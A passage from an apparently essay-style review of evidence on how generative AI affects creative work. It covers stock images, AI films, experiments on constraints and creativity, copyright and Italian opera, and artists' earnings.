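Fixed prices are harder on sellers. An artist gets a third of the net licence fee however good the picture is, so her income depends on how many images she sells. In the 2025 paper, the share of new images that sold fell by about five percentage points from an average of roughly a third. An artist who uses a generator can make up for this by uploading many more images, but one who still travels to locations and hires models can't, unless her pictures are good or unusual enough to sell anyway.

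The average quality of images made without AI went up slightly, which suggests that the artists who left were mostly the weaker ones. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar. This change in who was selling could raise the average even if nobody took better photographs. Asked about the artists who had been squeezed out, Goldberg said he wasn't sure whether it was a bad thing.

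Some of the decline came before AI images could compete. The platform announced its policy six months before it took effect, and in that time output of non-AI images fell by about 14% relative to the closed markets. Some artists may have left in anticipation or in protest. Others may have moved to the closed markets, which would exaggerate the effect, although Goldberg and Lam got similar results with comparison groups chosen to reduce this problem.

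Their measure of quality is also limited. They trained a model on images from before the change to predict from an image's content whether it would sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model picks the one that sold about 72% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Because it was trained on past sales, it measures how much a new picture resembles the pictures that used to sell. An AI imitation of a popular style might score higher than a brilliant photograph in a new style.

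The evidence on variety has become less favourable to AI. The 2025 paper found that AI images differed from those already on the platform and made the selection more varied. The 2026 revision finds that many AI images are very similar to one another, which may limit their value to buyers. It also finds that artists who don't use AI have moved into niches.

Images seem more exposed to this competition than books. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a popular image generator. Illustrators who didn't adopt AI uploaded less, but comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style across panels. A novel also has to stay consistent for hundreds of pages, and its readers often follow a particular author, whereas few people know who took a stock photo. If the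 need for consistency has protected comics and novels, that protection will weaken as the tools improve.

### AI-made film

For film there are only a few cases, far too few to tell whether cheap production has made films better or worse.

The Sanxingdui feature is the clearest case because its cost and takings are public. Its ticket sales in the first eleven days came to only a sixth of its cost, and the producer kept only part of that money. But if the studio's estimate for a conventional version is right, that version would have lost more than thirty times as much on the same takings. According to the selection model, studios that can afford more failures will try more unlikely projects, but we can't infer from one failure how often those projects will succeed.

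Small uses of AI in conventional productions have a better record. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the Argentine series *The Eternaut* had used generative AI for a shot of a collapsing building. He said the work took a tenth of the usual time and that the show couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise. The series topped Netflix's weekly chart of non-English shows. Its success owes little to AI, though, since it had a famous comic to adapt, a well-known star and a large human crew.

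The cheap AI dramas from Wuhan may matter more. If each viewer brought in one yuan, a drama that cost 5,000 yuan would need 5,000 viewers to cover its cost, instead of at least 300,000 at the old price. Producers can therefore make dramas for very small audiences. It is much less clear how many people watch these dramas, or whether they like them, than how little they cost to make.

Many other claims about savings are forecasts by studios and software firms, and actual results are sometimes worse. In *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) quote Charles Cecil, who runs the studio behind the *Broken Sword* games, calling AI "an expensive mistake".

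The loudest reactions to AI in film have come from people who work in film. According to Woodbridge and O'Hare, the company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival in September 2025 and said that talent agencies were interested in her. Within two days, the American actors' union declared that she was "not an actor". The union's response is evidence of what performers think of the technology, but not of whether audiences would watch her.

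### Hits from outside the gatekeepers

In music, independent labels' share of the best-selling albums roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, as recording became cheap. The nearest equivalent for generative tools is AI books' share of all use of new e-books, which rose from about 1% to 12% in two years. That growth came from a very large number of modestly popular books, and the top 200 books had not measurably improved by the end of 2025.

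Generative tools also had less of a barrier to remove. Amazon has let people publish e-books without a publisher's approval since 2008, and many self-published books had become best-sellers before ChatGPT existed. The remaining barrier was the work of writing a book, and so far the people who have used AI to skip most of that work are disproportionately new authors and established ones with weak sales. The self-published novel that sold 80,000 copies shows that a book with a lot of AI text can be a hit, but not that an outsider used AI to write a hit she couldn't have written herself, which would be the counterpart to a band making a successful record at home. AI has already won a large part of the stock image market, but a stock image only has to suit its purpose, and most never sell. No feature film made mainly with AI has had comparable success.

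All of these results come from weaker tools than people have now. The 2025 image study's data end in 2024, and the Amazon-wide book study's data end with releases from December 2025. The gap in popularity between AI books and others was already shrinking as models improved, and readers have had little time to rate books written with the newest models.

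## Limits, effort and originality in the making of art

On Amazon, books with AI text get fewer ratings than the same authors' other books, possibly because the authors don't work as hard on them. People who accept the scarcity argument would expect this. They would say that a tool that makes studio time free lets a songwriter put off deciding what matters in the song. The ratings aren't conclusive evidence, because authors choose which books to write with AI. Experiments are a better test because the researcher decides who works under which limits.

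### Chosen and imposed limits

Cheap production removes limits imposed by money or technology, but not limits that artists choose for themselves. A band with a four-track tape machine is held to four tracks because a bigger machine costs too much or doesn't exist yet, while a poet who writes a sonnet keeps to fourteen lines even though she could write forty.

The social theorist Jon Elster explains in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) why anyone would choose a limit, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In Elster's account, an artist first chooses constraints and then looks for the best work that fits them. A writer who could write anything can compare only a tiny fraction of her options. Once she has fixed the form and length, she can try alternatives until any small change would make the work worse. Elster calls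 this a local maximum, because a different form might have led to something better. He also thinks constraints stop helping when they leave too little to choose.

Constraints that nobody chose for artistic reasons can help in the same way, but whether they do is partly luck. A poet can pick a form that suits her subject and drop it if the poem isn't working. A band recording on a four-track tape machine gets four tracks regardless of what the song needs, but it also can't abandon that limit when the chorus sounds thin. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he didn't trust himself to keep a promise. If artists are like him, a limit they can cancel with a click is weaker than one that the price of equipment enforces.

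Imposed limits sometimes turn into chosen ones. Rubin, in *Little Happier*, traces the three-minute pop song to early records, which held only three to five minutes a side. Streaming services accept songs of almost any length, but most hits are still short. In 1995 the Danish directors Lars von Trier and Thomas Vinterberg deliberately copied the conditions of a film-maker with very little money when they drew up the Dogme 95 rules, which banned special lighting, built sets and added music.

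### The trouble with famous cases

The Beatles made *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* (1967) on four-track machines. When the tracks were full, the engineers mixed them down onto another tape to make room. Each mix added noise and permanently set the balance between the instruments, so the band had to commit to sounds early. Robert Rodriguez shot *El Mariachi* (1992) for about $7,000. Film stock was such a large part of the cost that he mostly filmed one take of each shot, which forced him to plan the editing in advance. The film won an audience award at Sundance.

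Both stories are true, but each has a counterexample. The Beatles had few tracks to record on when they made *Sgt. Pepper*, but they had almost unlimited time and reportedly spent about 700 hours on it. They had recorded ten of the fourteen songs on their first album in a day. Two years after *Sgt. Pepper*, they made most of *Abbey Road* on eight tracks, and many critics rate it as highly. Francis Ford Coppola shot more than 200 hours of film for *Apocalypse Now* (1979), or over ninety minutes for every minute he used.

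Every work is made under some limits, so anyone explaining a success can always find one to credit. We also rarely hear about the bands whose four-track recordings sounded cramped, or the directors whose only take was out of focus. This is survivorship bias again, and collecting more anecdotes about successful artists won't correct it. We need to compare similar people who worked with and without a given limit.

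### Experiments with small limits

*The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) tested whether having to use a particular word makes greeting-card rhymes more creative. The title refers to the children's book that Dr. Seuss wrote with only 50 different words, after a challenge from his publisher. Haught-Tromp asked 64 students to write two-line rhymes with messages such as "good luck" and "feel better". In one block of cards they had to include a given noun, such as *frog* or *harp*, and in the other they could write what they liked. Three judges, who didn't know about the two conditions, scored the rhymes for creativity from 1 to 10. Rhymes with a required noun averaged 5.18 and the rest averaged 4.29.

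Haught-Tromp attributes the effect to people taking the most familiar route when they have a free choice. One student with no required word wrote "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better." A requirement to mention a harp would rule out that couplet. The effect also lasted for a while after the requirement was lifted. Free rhymes averaged 4.80 when students wrote them after the constrained ones, but only 3.83 when they wrote them first. General practice doesn't seem to explain this, because the constrained rhymes were no better when they came second.

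In a second experiment, 46 students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use them in rhymes. Judges rated the creativity of these rhymes at 5.13 on average, against 4.36 for rhymes written without the nouns. This result is more useful for judging the scarcity argument because the students set their own limit in a few seconds at no cost, and someone with a song generator could do the same. However, the judges were psychology undergraduates, and they may have found some rhymes creative just because a word was unexpected, such as "frog" in a get-well card.

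Mehta and Zhu (2015), in *Creating When You Have Less*, studied how thinking about scarcity affects creativity. In one experiment, described by Business Psychology, people spent three minutes writing about growing up with scarce or abundant resources, then proposed uses for 250 sheets of bubble wrap. The scarcity group had more novel ideas, and the other five experiments had similar results. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Scarcity, not abundance, enhances consumer creativity, study says*, the control group did about as well as the abundance group, which Mehta explains by saying that Americans already live with abundance.

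The evidence for this finding is weak. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 scarcity experiments, with two and a half times as many people as the originals, in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021). Only four gave significant results again, and three of those were about how people handle money. The 20 included one of Mehta and Zhu's problem-solving experiments. Among 319 participants, 27% of the scarcity group and 29% of the abundance group solved the problem. A published reply, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), disputes the audit's picture of the field, and the audit didn't retest Mehta and Zhu's other five experiments. Even if they all held up, remembering a poor childhood for three minutes is very different from being unable to afford film.

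Scopelliti, Cillo and colleagues (2014), in *How Do Financial Constraints Affect Creativity?*, studied a limit closer to the one that cheap production removes. In four experiments, people with tight budgets thought of more creative products than people with looser ones, even though they used fewer materials and spent less. But the participants didn't have to make the products, and a budget that improves the idea for a film can still be too small to make the film well.

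### Do moderate limits work best?

Reviews of many studies have found mixed results. In *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019) reviewed 145 studies from leading management journals and sorted limits into three groups: those on inputs such as time, money and materials, those on process such as compulsory procedures, and those on what the output must contain. The tape machine limits inputs, while Haught-Tromp's nouns and the rules of the sonnet limit the output.

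The evidence on inputs was the most contradictory. Companies with spare money and staff generally spent more on research, filed more patents and launched more products. But some studies found that spare resources made managers complacent, and entrepreneurs who were short of money often found clever new uses for what they had. Deadlines reduced people's enjoyment of the work in some studies and spurred them on in others. (Experiments on creative tasks tend to favour longer time limits over shorter ones, which is bad news for anyone who credits short studio sessions.)

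Acar and colleagues reconcile these results by proposing an inverted U, in which moderate limits help and severe ones hurt. The model is plausible and agrees with Elster, but they built it to fit conflicting studies, and nobody measured the whole curve in one experiment. It is also hard to disprove, because a limit can be classed as moderate or severe after its effect is known. To test the model, researchers would have to decide beforehand whether four tracks is a moderate limit for a particular song.

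*(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022) pooled 111 published and unpublished studies and found that constraints and creativity were positively associated on average. That average combines such different limits that it is of little use to someone deciding whether to rent a cheaper studio. Both this review and the one by Acar and colleagues draw heavily on studies of workplaces and psychology tasks. Acar and colleagues define a constraint as something imposed from outside, so their review doesn't cover limits that artists choose for themselves.

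### Illustrators with and without AI

Generative tools make the work itself easier, which none of these studies did. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such a tool on 219 artists in China in the summer of 2024. Each artist made two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each picture. A control group of 51 drew both pictures without AI. The other 168 drew the first without AI and could use an image generator, Tiamat, for the second. Prizes of up to 10,000 yuan gave everyone a reason to try hard. Chen and colleagues call the participants professional illustrators, but their average age was 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

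The artists recorded themselves at work, and the researchers took a snapshot from the recordings every 15 minutes. Twelve experts scored the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100 without knowing who had made them or how. At least five experts scored each picture. The scores gave a curve of quality over time for each of the 146 artists, out of 219, who had a usable recording.

With AI, average quality reached 53 points in 15 minutes, a level that took 60 minutes without it. Gains with AI then slowed, and after an hour further work brought no measurable improvement, while artists without AI kept improving until about two hours. Among those who worked the full 150 minutes, quality no longer differed significantly between the two groups. "Going from reasonably good to excellent was harder to achieve," Jie Gong, one of the researchers, told the HKU Bulletin (2026).

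Many artists with access to AI stopped early. Access cut working time by 24 minutes on average, and 77% of the artists who used AI spent less time than they had on their first picture. Most people without AI worked until the time limit, as did one cluster of artists with it, but a new cluster stopped at around an hour.

Chen and colleagues call this a "mediocrity trap" and report that 36% of the AI users scored lower on their second picture than on their first. Most of them had also worked for less time. But if AI had made no difference and scores varied by chance, about half of the artists would have scored lower the second time. Many of the 36% were therefore probably just unlucky with their second picture, and we can't tell how many did worse because of AI.

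Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The share of poor pictures fell and the share of high-quality pictures rose, whereas a trap that produced mediocre work should have reduced the high-quality share. The artists with the lowest scores on their first picture seemed to gain most from AI, although this difference could also be due to chance.

Spending the saved time on the work may not have improved it much either. Without AI, artists who worked ten minutes longer scored only about 0.3 points higher out of 100, so 24 minutes would correspond to about 0.7 points. This probably understates what each person gains by continuing, because it compares different people, and slower artists may need more time to reach the same standard. With AI, there was no relationship between time and final quality.

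In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, people were more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought little improvement, whether or not they used AI. A gain that was 10 points smaller raised the chance of stopping by about 3 percentage points in both cases. Although the paper's title suggests that the tool made people care less, the artists seem to have wanted quality as much as before, but they reached the point of small gains sooner with AI.

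It is unclear how far this applies to art in general, because the experiment didn't test more than 150 minutes of work. Gerard Dou spent weeks painting a broom, and a novelist may write five drafts. The flat part of the curve may also reflect the tools of 2024, which were poor at changing one detail without disturbing the rest. Newer generators do this more reliably, so an extra hour of work with them may achieve more.

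### Do AI-assisted works become more alike?

A picture can be good and still look like everyone else's. In the best-known early study of this, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes more such results. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, each new human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a new essay by GPT-4.

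Unlike most published authors, the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had no particular reason to differ from each other. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) therefore varied what people were paid for. In their first experiment, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words, and in the second, 400 wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each experiment could use a chatbot as they liked, and half had none. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

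To measure similarity, a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its content and style. The similarity of two texts with vectors *a* and *b* is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Jo and Raghavan averaged each text's similarity to all the others in its group, and repeated this with seven language models because no single one is standard.

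AI made the texts more alike under both kinds of payment, and the difference was significant in 19 of 28 comparisons. The chatbot's first full drafts were the most repetitive, and many of the stories opened with someone waking up. These drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, so people removed much of the sameness as they revised.

Among people with AI, the camera pitches written for an originality bonus were more varied than those written for a quality bonus on six of the seven measures. The stories showed a similar tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant. The originality bonus didn't make AI-assisted writing as varied as writing without AI in either experiment.

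People with the originality bonus still used the chatbot but copied less from it. In their median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the chatbot, compared with 87% for people with the quality bonus. Another AI model rated the originality-bonus pitches slightly lower on technical quality. Poor writing doesn't explain their greater variety, though, because they were also more varied than other pitches with the same quality score.

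The experiment can't separate the effect of rewarding originality from the effect of competition, because only the most original entries won the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. This hardly matters for published art, since a novelist who wants to stand out also has rivals.

Researchers disagree about which features of the work become more alike. In the short stories Jo and Raghavan studied, people varied the wording, but the deeper structure and style stayed similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds the reverse among people who shared a narrow task and could see public examples. Their submissions grew more alike in syntax, with no comparable loss of variety in meaning. Chen and colleagues think the illustrations they studied remained as varied as before, but they compared one-sentence captions, which could differ greatly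 even if the pictures had the same glossy finish.

Similarity among works can limit how good the best one is, as well as bore readers. The best of 100 independent works is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. Suppose that half of the variation in quality comes from something all the works share, such as the strengths and weaknesses of one model. The shared part raises or lowers all of them together, so only the other half helps the best one stand out. The best of 1,000 works is then on average only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean (3.2 × √0.5), which is lower than the best of 100 independent works. These numbers are only an illustration, because two stories can have similar plots and differ greatly in quality. But they show how a large number of works from a few popular models could improve the best work less than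 their number suggests.

### Discipline as a choice

Fast, inexpensive execution removes the pressure that expensive tape and slow drawing put on everyone. People can still impose limits on themselves, and the experiments suggest that they do when they have a reason to. People copied less when offered a bonus for originality. Some illustrators with AI worked to the end of their 150 minutes, and a fifth of those with access to the generator didn't use it at all. Discipline is now more of a choice, and many people exercise less of it when further effort brings them little.

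Choosing well may also mean knowing when to stop asking AI for help. In a writing experiment by Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian, participants who had ChatGPT but never used it did no better than those without it. Scores rose with the number of requests up to about eight, then fell. Participants chose how often to ask, so those who asked twenty times may just have been struggling. Jo and Raghavan found that the participants who copied most had more experience with AI, so experience doesn't necessarily make people less dependent on it.

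The number of requests is a crude measure of effort. Cao points out that someone can write many prompts, generate many versions and pick a favourite while staying within the possibilities the system offers. Cao's test is whether the person's own reasons change the direction of the work, which includes being able to reject the system's defaults. A painter who asks for three sunsets and then realises the picture should show a car park passes this test, while one who asks for forty fails it if they only pick the prettiest.

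Years of practice seem to help with such judgements. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) compared 50 professional artists with similar people who weren't artists, all using the same image generator. The artists copied pictures more accurately and had more varied ideas, although the tool did all the drawing. This gives some support to Kennelty's view that the hours of practice benefit the musician, but people with a good eye are also more likely to become artists in the first place. And GPT-4o, which had never practised drawing, matched the artists at copying and did slightly better on average at the creative task.

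None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see what happens to people who skip the practice. Van Goyen trained for years before he could paint quickly, and the artists who used the image generator had already learned to draw. A fourteen-year-old who starts with a generator can still spend years learning to draw. But she will have to do it while her friends make polished pictures in seconds, and she won't know for a long time whether the practice has made her own pictures any better.

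## Copyright, artists' income and the supply of good work

Many artists have paid for their years of practice by selling work. An oil painting is hard to duplicate, but anyone can copy a song or a novel for almost nothing, so songwriters and novelists depend on copyright law to keep copies scarce.

### Scarcity made by law

Copyright lets the maker of a work stop other people from copying and selling it. Suppose a song costs $10,000 to make and nothing to copy. Five thousand people would pay up to $4 for it, and another 5,000 would pay up to $1. Without copyright, rival sellers copy the song and undercut each other until the price is close to zero. All 10,000 people get it, but its maker loses $10,000, and if she expects this she may not make it. With copyright, she can charge $4, sell 5,000 copies and make a $10,000 profit. The other 5,000 people go without the song, even though it would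 cost nothing to give it to them, and they miss out on a total of $5,000 worth of enjoyment.

Copyright also covers adaptations, so it can stop later artists from building on a work. How much of this restriction is worth accepting depends on what works cost to produce. The economists de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) point out in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* that cheaper creation needs less incentive, all else being equal. A song that cost $1,000 to make would break even after selling 10,000 copies at ten cents each. They also distinguish creating a work from developing it into a product. Some people write novels they never publish, but few investors would finance a film that anyone could copy and sell.

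### Italian opera before and after copyright

Most countries have had copyright for so long that it is hard to know what artists would do without it. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, use Napoleon's conquest of Italy as a natural experiment, because the timing of battles, not the state of opera, determined which states adopted copyright first. Lombardy and Venetia came under French influence early and adopted France's copyright law in 1801. It gave composers exclusive rights for life, and their heirs the same rights for ten more years. Other Italian states came under French rule after 1804 and received France's new civil code, which didn't introduce copyright, so they had none until at least 1826.

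Before 1801 a theatre paid a composer once, on delivery. If the opera succeeded, rival theatres could bribe a copyist for the score or get a minor composer to rebuild the orchestral parts from the printed vocal music. Under the copyright law of 1801, composers could charge for repeat performances. In 1802 Giuseppe Mosca signed a contract with La Scala in Milan for 3,500 francs, plus 250 francs for each repeat that season.

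Giorcelli and Moser collected data on 2,598 operas that premiered in eight states between 1770 and 1900, written by 705 Italian-born composers. Their main comparison covers 1781 to 1820. They measured immediate success by whether an opera appears in a standard reference work on notable performances, and longevity partly by whether Amazon still sold a complete recording in 2014.

| New operas per state per year | Lombardy and Venetia, before → after 1801 | Other states, before → after 1801 |
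| --- | --- | --- |
| All operas | 1.6 → 4.6 | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| Notable in their time | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| On sale in 2014 | 0.03 → 0.4 | 0.03 → 0.2 |

Copyright added an estimated 2.2 operas per state per year, or 157% of the earlier average of 1.4, after allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected all of Italy. Counting only operas that the Metropolitan Opera in New York has staged since 1900, the estimated increase was about 0.45 a year.

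Copyright also raised the share of operas that were notable by about ten percentage points, from 5.5%. In the selection model, making more works lowers the share that are exceptional, so the rise must have had another cause. Copyright gave composers a reason to write operas that theatres would want to repeat, and more money to live on while they wrote them.

The quality result is based on few works. At 0.6 notable operas per state per year, two states would produce about 24 in twenty years, and Rossini alone premiered more than a dozen operas in Milan and Venice in the 1810s. But the main results hold when Giorcelli and Moser leave out the most prolific fifth of composers. Milan was also the capital of Napoleon's new republic, and that status could have attracted money and talent with or without copyright. Leaving out both Milan and Venice reduces the increase to 66%, which is still large.

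Some of the gain may also have been another country's loss. The number of Italian composers returning each year from France and Austria to Lombardy and Venetia rose from 1.25 to 4.75, and they added more to the quality of the operas than to their number. Some of their successes might otherwise have premiered in Paris or Vienna. Copyright was not necessary for a masterpiece, either. Rossini wrote *The Barber of Seville* in a few weeks for a theatre in Rome, which had no copyright law at the time.

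Longer copyright terms had much less effect. Composers in Lombardy and Venetia produced 5.59 operas per state per year under the original term, 5.60 after an extension to life plus thirty years in 1840, and 5.1 after another extension in 1865. The later decline may have had other causes, but there is no sign of a benefit. For a composer of average age, the original law protected an opera for about 39 years after its premiere. By then theatres were still performing only 27 of 173 notable operas, so very few composers stood to gain from a longer term.

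Copyright also restricted use. After an opera premiered in Lombardy or Venetia under the new law, no other theatre in either region staged it, according to the performance records, although theatres kept staging older operas. A copyright owner can reduce this loss by charging poorer customers less. In 1850 the publisher Ricordi proposed this to Giuseppe Verdi, explaining that many small theatres paying 250 or 300 lire each would bring in far more than ten or twelve paying a thousand. In the song example, the owner would need a way to charge some people $4 and the rest $1.

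### When stars earn more

American record revenue collapsed after Napster, but Waldfogel's critic-based index of music quality did not fall. If more income led to better operas, this loss of revenue should have made pop music worse.

Glynn Lunney, a law professor, argues in his 2018 book *Copyright's Excess* that high revenue made the most successful musicians less productive. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, he found that top artists in the 1990s made fewer studio albums and fewer hits in the first ten years of their careers than top artists in the 1960s or the 2000s, when the industry earned less. Lunney's explanation is that past a certain income, people who earn more choose to work less.

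His articles support the same conclusion. Lunney (2016), in *Empirical Copyright*, found that as record sales fell, fewer new artists entered the Hot 100, America's main singles chart, but each had more hits, and their total number of hits rose. His later study of songwriters, *Copyright, Incentives, and Popular Music Composition* (2025), found that higher revenue was associated with lower-quality hits and less productive new writers. One measure of output rose with revenue, but the result wasn't robust, and he remarks that one positive result was to be expected after hundreds of regressions.

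These are correlations across a few decades in which much else changed. Until December 1998, for example, a song had to be on sale as a single to enter the Hot 100, and labels often held singles back to sell albums. Some stars of the 1990s may therefore have had fewer official hits without recording fewer popular songs. This wouldn't explain why they made fewer albums, but the influence of record companies might. Rub (2020) stresses in *Incentivizing Top-Musicians* that these companies strongly affect what artists are paid and what they produce.

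Rub accepts that revenue and output are barely related, but doubts that stars used their higher earnings to take more time off. He thinks they are too rich for another million to affect how much they work, and that they keep working because they enjoy it and like being seen as successful. On either explanation, paying stars more gives listeners very little extra music.

### Enough to live on

Verdi's career suggests how the opera and pop findings could both be right. He wrote fourteen operas in the 1840s, a period he later compared to life as a galley slave. As copyright income made him rich, he slowed to seven in the 1850s and then to one a decade from the 1870s: *Aida*, *Otello* and *Falstaff*. The Common Reader's *The Economics of Musical Copyright* concludes that the money led him to put less effort into composing. By Lunney's measure this was a loss, but few opera lovers would swap *Otello*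 and *Falstaff* for another half-dozen operas written in a hurry. (Scholars disagree about whether the late works are better. Verdi was also nearly eighty when he finished *Falstaff*, so money wasn't the only reason he had slowed down.)

Income has its largest effect when it lets someone work at all. A composer who earns 60% of what he needs from opera has to teach part of the week. If royalties make up the other 40%, he can compose full-time. Doubling the income of a star who already composes full-time doesn't free up any more of her time. Italian composers in 1801 started from no royalties, while the American record industry in 1999 started from the highest revenue in its history.

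Two other differences help explain why music survived the collapse. Recording costs fell at the same time, so musicians needed less money to keep going, and record sales were only part of their income. A Citi report that Rub cites shows that total American music revenue recovered after 2009, mainly because of concerts and subscriptions.

Lunney's finding that fewer new artists appeared as sales fell also fits this account, because newcomers are the most likely to be short of money. His study of songwriters fits less well, since it found no link between revenue and the number of new hit writers. It is plausible that some income matters a great deal and further income hardly at all, but nobody has tested this directly by following artists at different incomes. If this is right, an industry's total revenue is a poor guide to how much good work it will produce, and the number of people who can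 afford to keep working matters more. Lunney and Rub both conclude that copyright should do more for artists on the margin than for superstars.

### Substitutes that copyright doesn't stop

Generative tools lower production cost, so an artist needs less reward for each work. But they can also lower the reward, and copyright offers limited protection against this. Copyright can stop a rival from selling copies of an illustrator's dragon. It generally can't stop the rival from selling a new dragon in the same style, which a generator can make for a few cents. Napster gave people the same song for free, whereas a generator gives them something else that may do just as well. (The rival may have little protection either. De Rassenfosse and colleagues note that most copyright offices have refused to protect work with little or no human input.)

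*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) studied how artists responded to an image generator on DeviantArt, one of the largest sites for sharing art. The site launched the generator, DreamUp, in November 2022 and made its members' pictures available as training data by default. After two days of protest it changed the default, but many artists stayed angry. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, whose fantasy creatures a generator can easily imitate, with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. Neither group used AI in the work they posted. The digital artists had been posting about 1.4 works a month, and they cut this by 21% relative to the craft artists, or roughly one fewer work every three months. Lin's alternative estimates range from 10% to 19%, and some are not statistically significant.

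Most of the pictures missing from DeviantArt probably still exist. Among 1,467 artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram, the digital artists posted less on DeviantArt but about as much as before on Instagram. They didn't hold back their best work in particular, and the better artists held back no more than the others. Their pictures got about as many views as before, so losing their audience to AI doesn't seem to be why they posted less. Lin attributes the withdrawal to worries about copyright, although some of it may have been a protest against the site. DreamUp also launched within months of several other generators, so it is hard to isolate the effect of DeviantArt's policy.

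Lin also cites a study that better separates the effect of artists' fear that their work will be used to train AI from the effect of competition from AI. A stock-image site released 25,000 photographs for AI research, and the photographers whose work was included cut their new uploads by 40%. Professionals cut theirs more than amateurs did.

Artists also respond to competition from AI images. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators on Pixiv posted less if they drew characters from series that attracted many AI images, such as Pokémon. Illustrators more exposed to AI also started drawing a wider range of series and avoided tags that were common on AI images. Sales of images made without AI fell on the stock marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. Lost sales threaten future work more directly than what happened on DeviantArt, where artists hid work they were still making. Hiding work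 is bad for other artists who learn from it, but it isn't a fall in production.

### Artists' earnings since 2022

The broadest evidence on income is less alarming than these cases suggest. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis 2025, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) uses national wage and household surveys from 2017 to 2024 to compare American artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others through 2023, and some estimates show a slight rise. The employment results were mixed, and some estimates show weaker growth in the more exposed occupations.

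Artists' hours changed more clearly than their pay. In an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be spending more time trying out and revising ideas without earning more. If so, their hourly pay has fallen even though their annual earnings look healthy.

The study could miss a good deal of harm. It measures exposure to language models, so it may understate the threat to illustrators from image generators or to composers from song generators. It compares artists only with other artists, so it would not detect a loss that affected all of them equally. Average earnings can also hold steady because struggling artists have found other jobs.

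Freelancers seem to have done worse. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that writers, designers and other creative freelancers on an online job market lost work and earnings after generative tools arrived. A client can stop commissioning a freelancer overnight, while cutting a salaried job usually takes longer. There is much less evidence on composers, and most of it consists of predictions that background music will be easy to automate.

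Salaried jobs have declined as well. Three economists at the US Copyright Office, Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), examined payroll jobs in film, sound recording, publishing and broadcasting in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*. Employment in these industries fell by 6.0% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, while it rose by 3.9% in other industries. They don't claim that AI was the cause. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, the industries studied had an unusual recovery from the pandemic, and "publishing" here includes software companies.

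### How beginners pay for their training

A fall in earnings could do the most damage at the start of a career. Beginners often learn on low-paid work that only has to be adequate, such as a logo for a café or music for a training video. A generator can do this kind of work for almost nothing.

A made-up example shows how much the loss of small commissions could matter. Suppose 1,000 people start out as illustrators and need eight years to become really good. If small commissions keep most of them going and 5% give up each year, 663 are still drawing after eight years. If the commissions disappear and 20% give up each year, only 168 are left, about three-quarters fewer. Buyers wouldn't notice for years, because the illustrators they already hire trained under the old conditions. The drop couldn't have shown up yet in the evidence on quality since 2022.

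How much exceptional work was lost would depend on who gave up. The best illustrators of 2035 might be as good as today's if the least promising beginners left, but if people left because they couldn't pay the rent, who left would have little to do with talent.

Very little evidence bears on this directly. The closest is Palmedo and colleagues' finding that fewer people aged 22 to 24 worked in these creative industries in cities where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills. The relationship became stronger after 2022, but it existed before generative tools were widely available, and the data don't show what work these people did or whether they were training to be artists. A study would have to follow beginners for a decade to find out how many gave up and what the others went on to make.

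Artists have never learned only through paid beginner's work. A young director can now use the same cheap tools to make a whole film and learn from her mistakes, if she has another way to support herself. Many Italian opera composers learned at home. Of the 493 whose fathers' occupations Giorcelli and Moser identified, 210 had fathers who were musicians and 141 had fathers who were composers. If small commissions disappear, more of the next generation of artists may come from families like these, or from those that can afford to support them while they practise.

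## Finding good work among too many works

A young director who makes a whole film with cheap tools still has to get somebody to watch it. Thousands of other people can now make films, but viewers have no more hours in the day than before.

The economist Herbert Simon described this problem in a 1971 essay that the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes. He compared information to rabbits. A world rich in rabbits soon becomes poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat it. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, also quote the end of that sentence, which says that people then need to allocate their attention efficiently.

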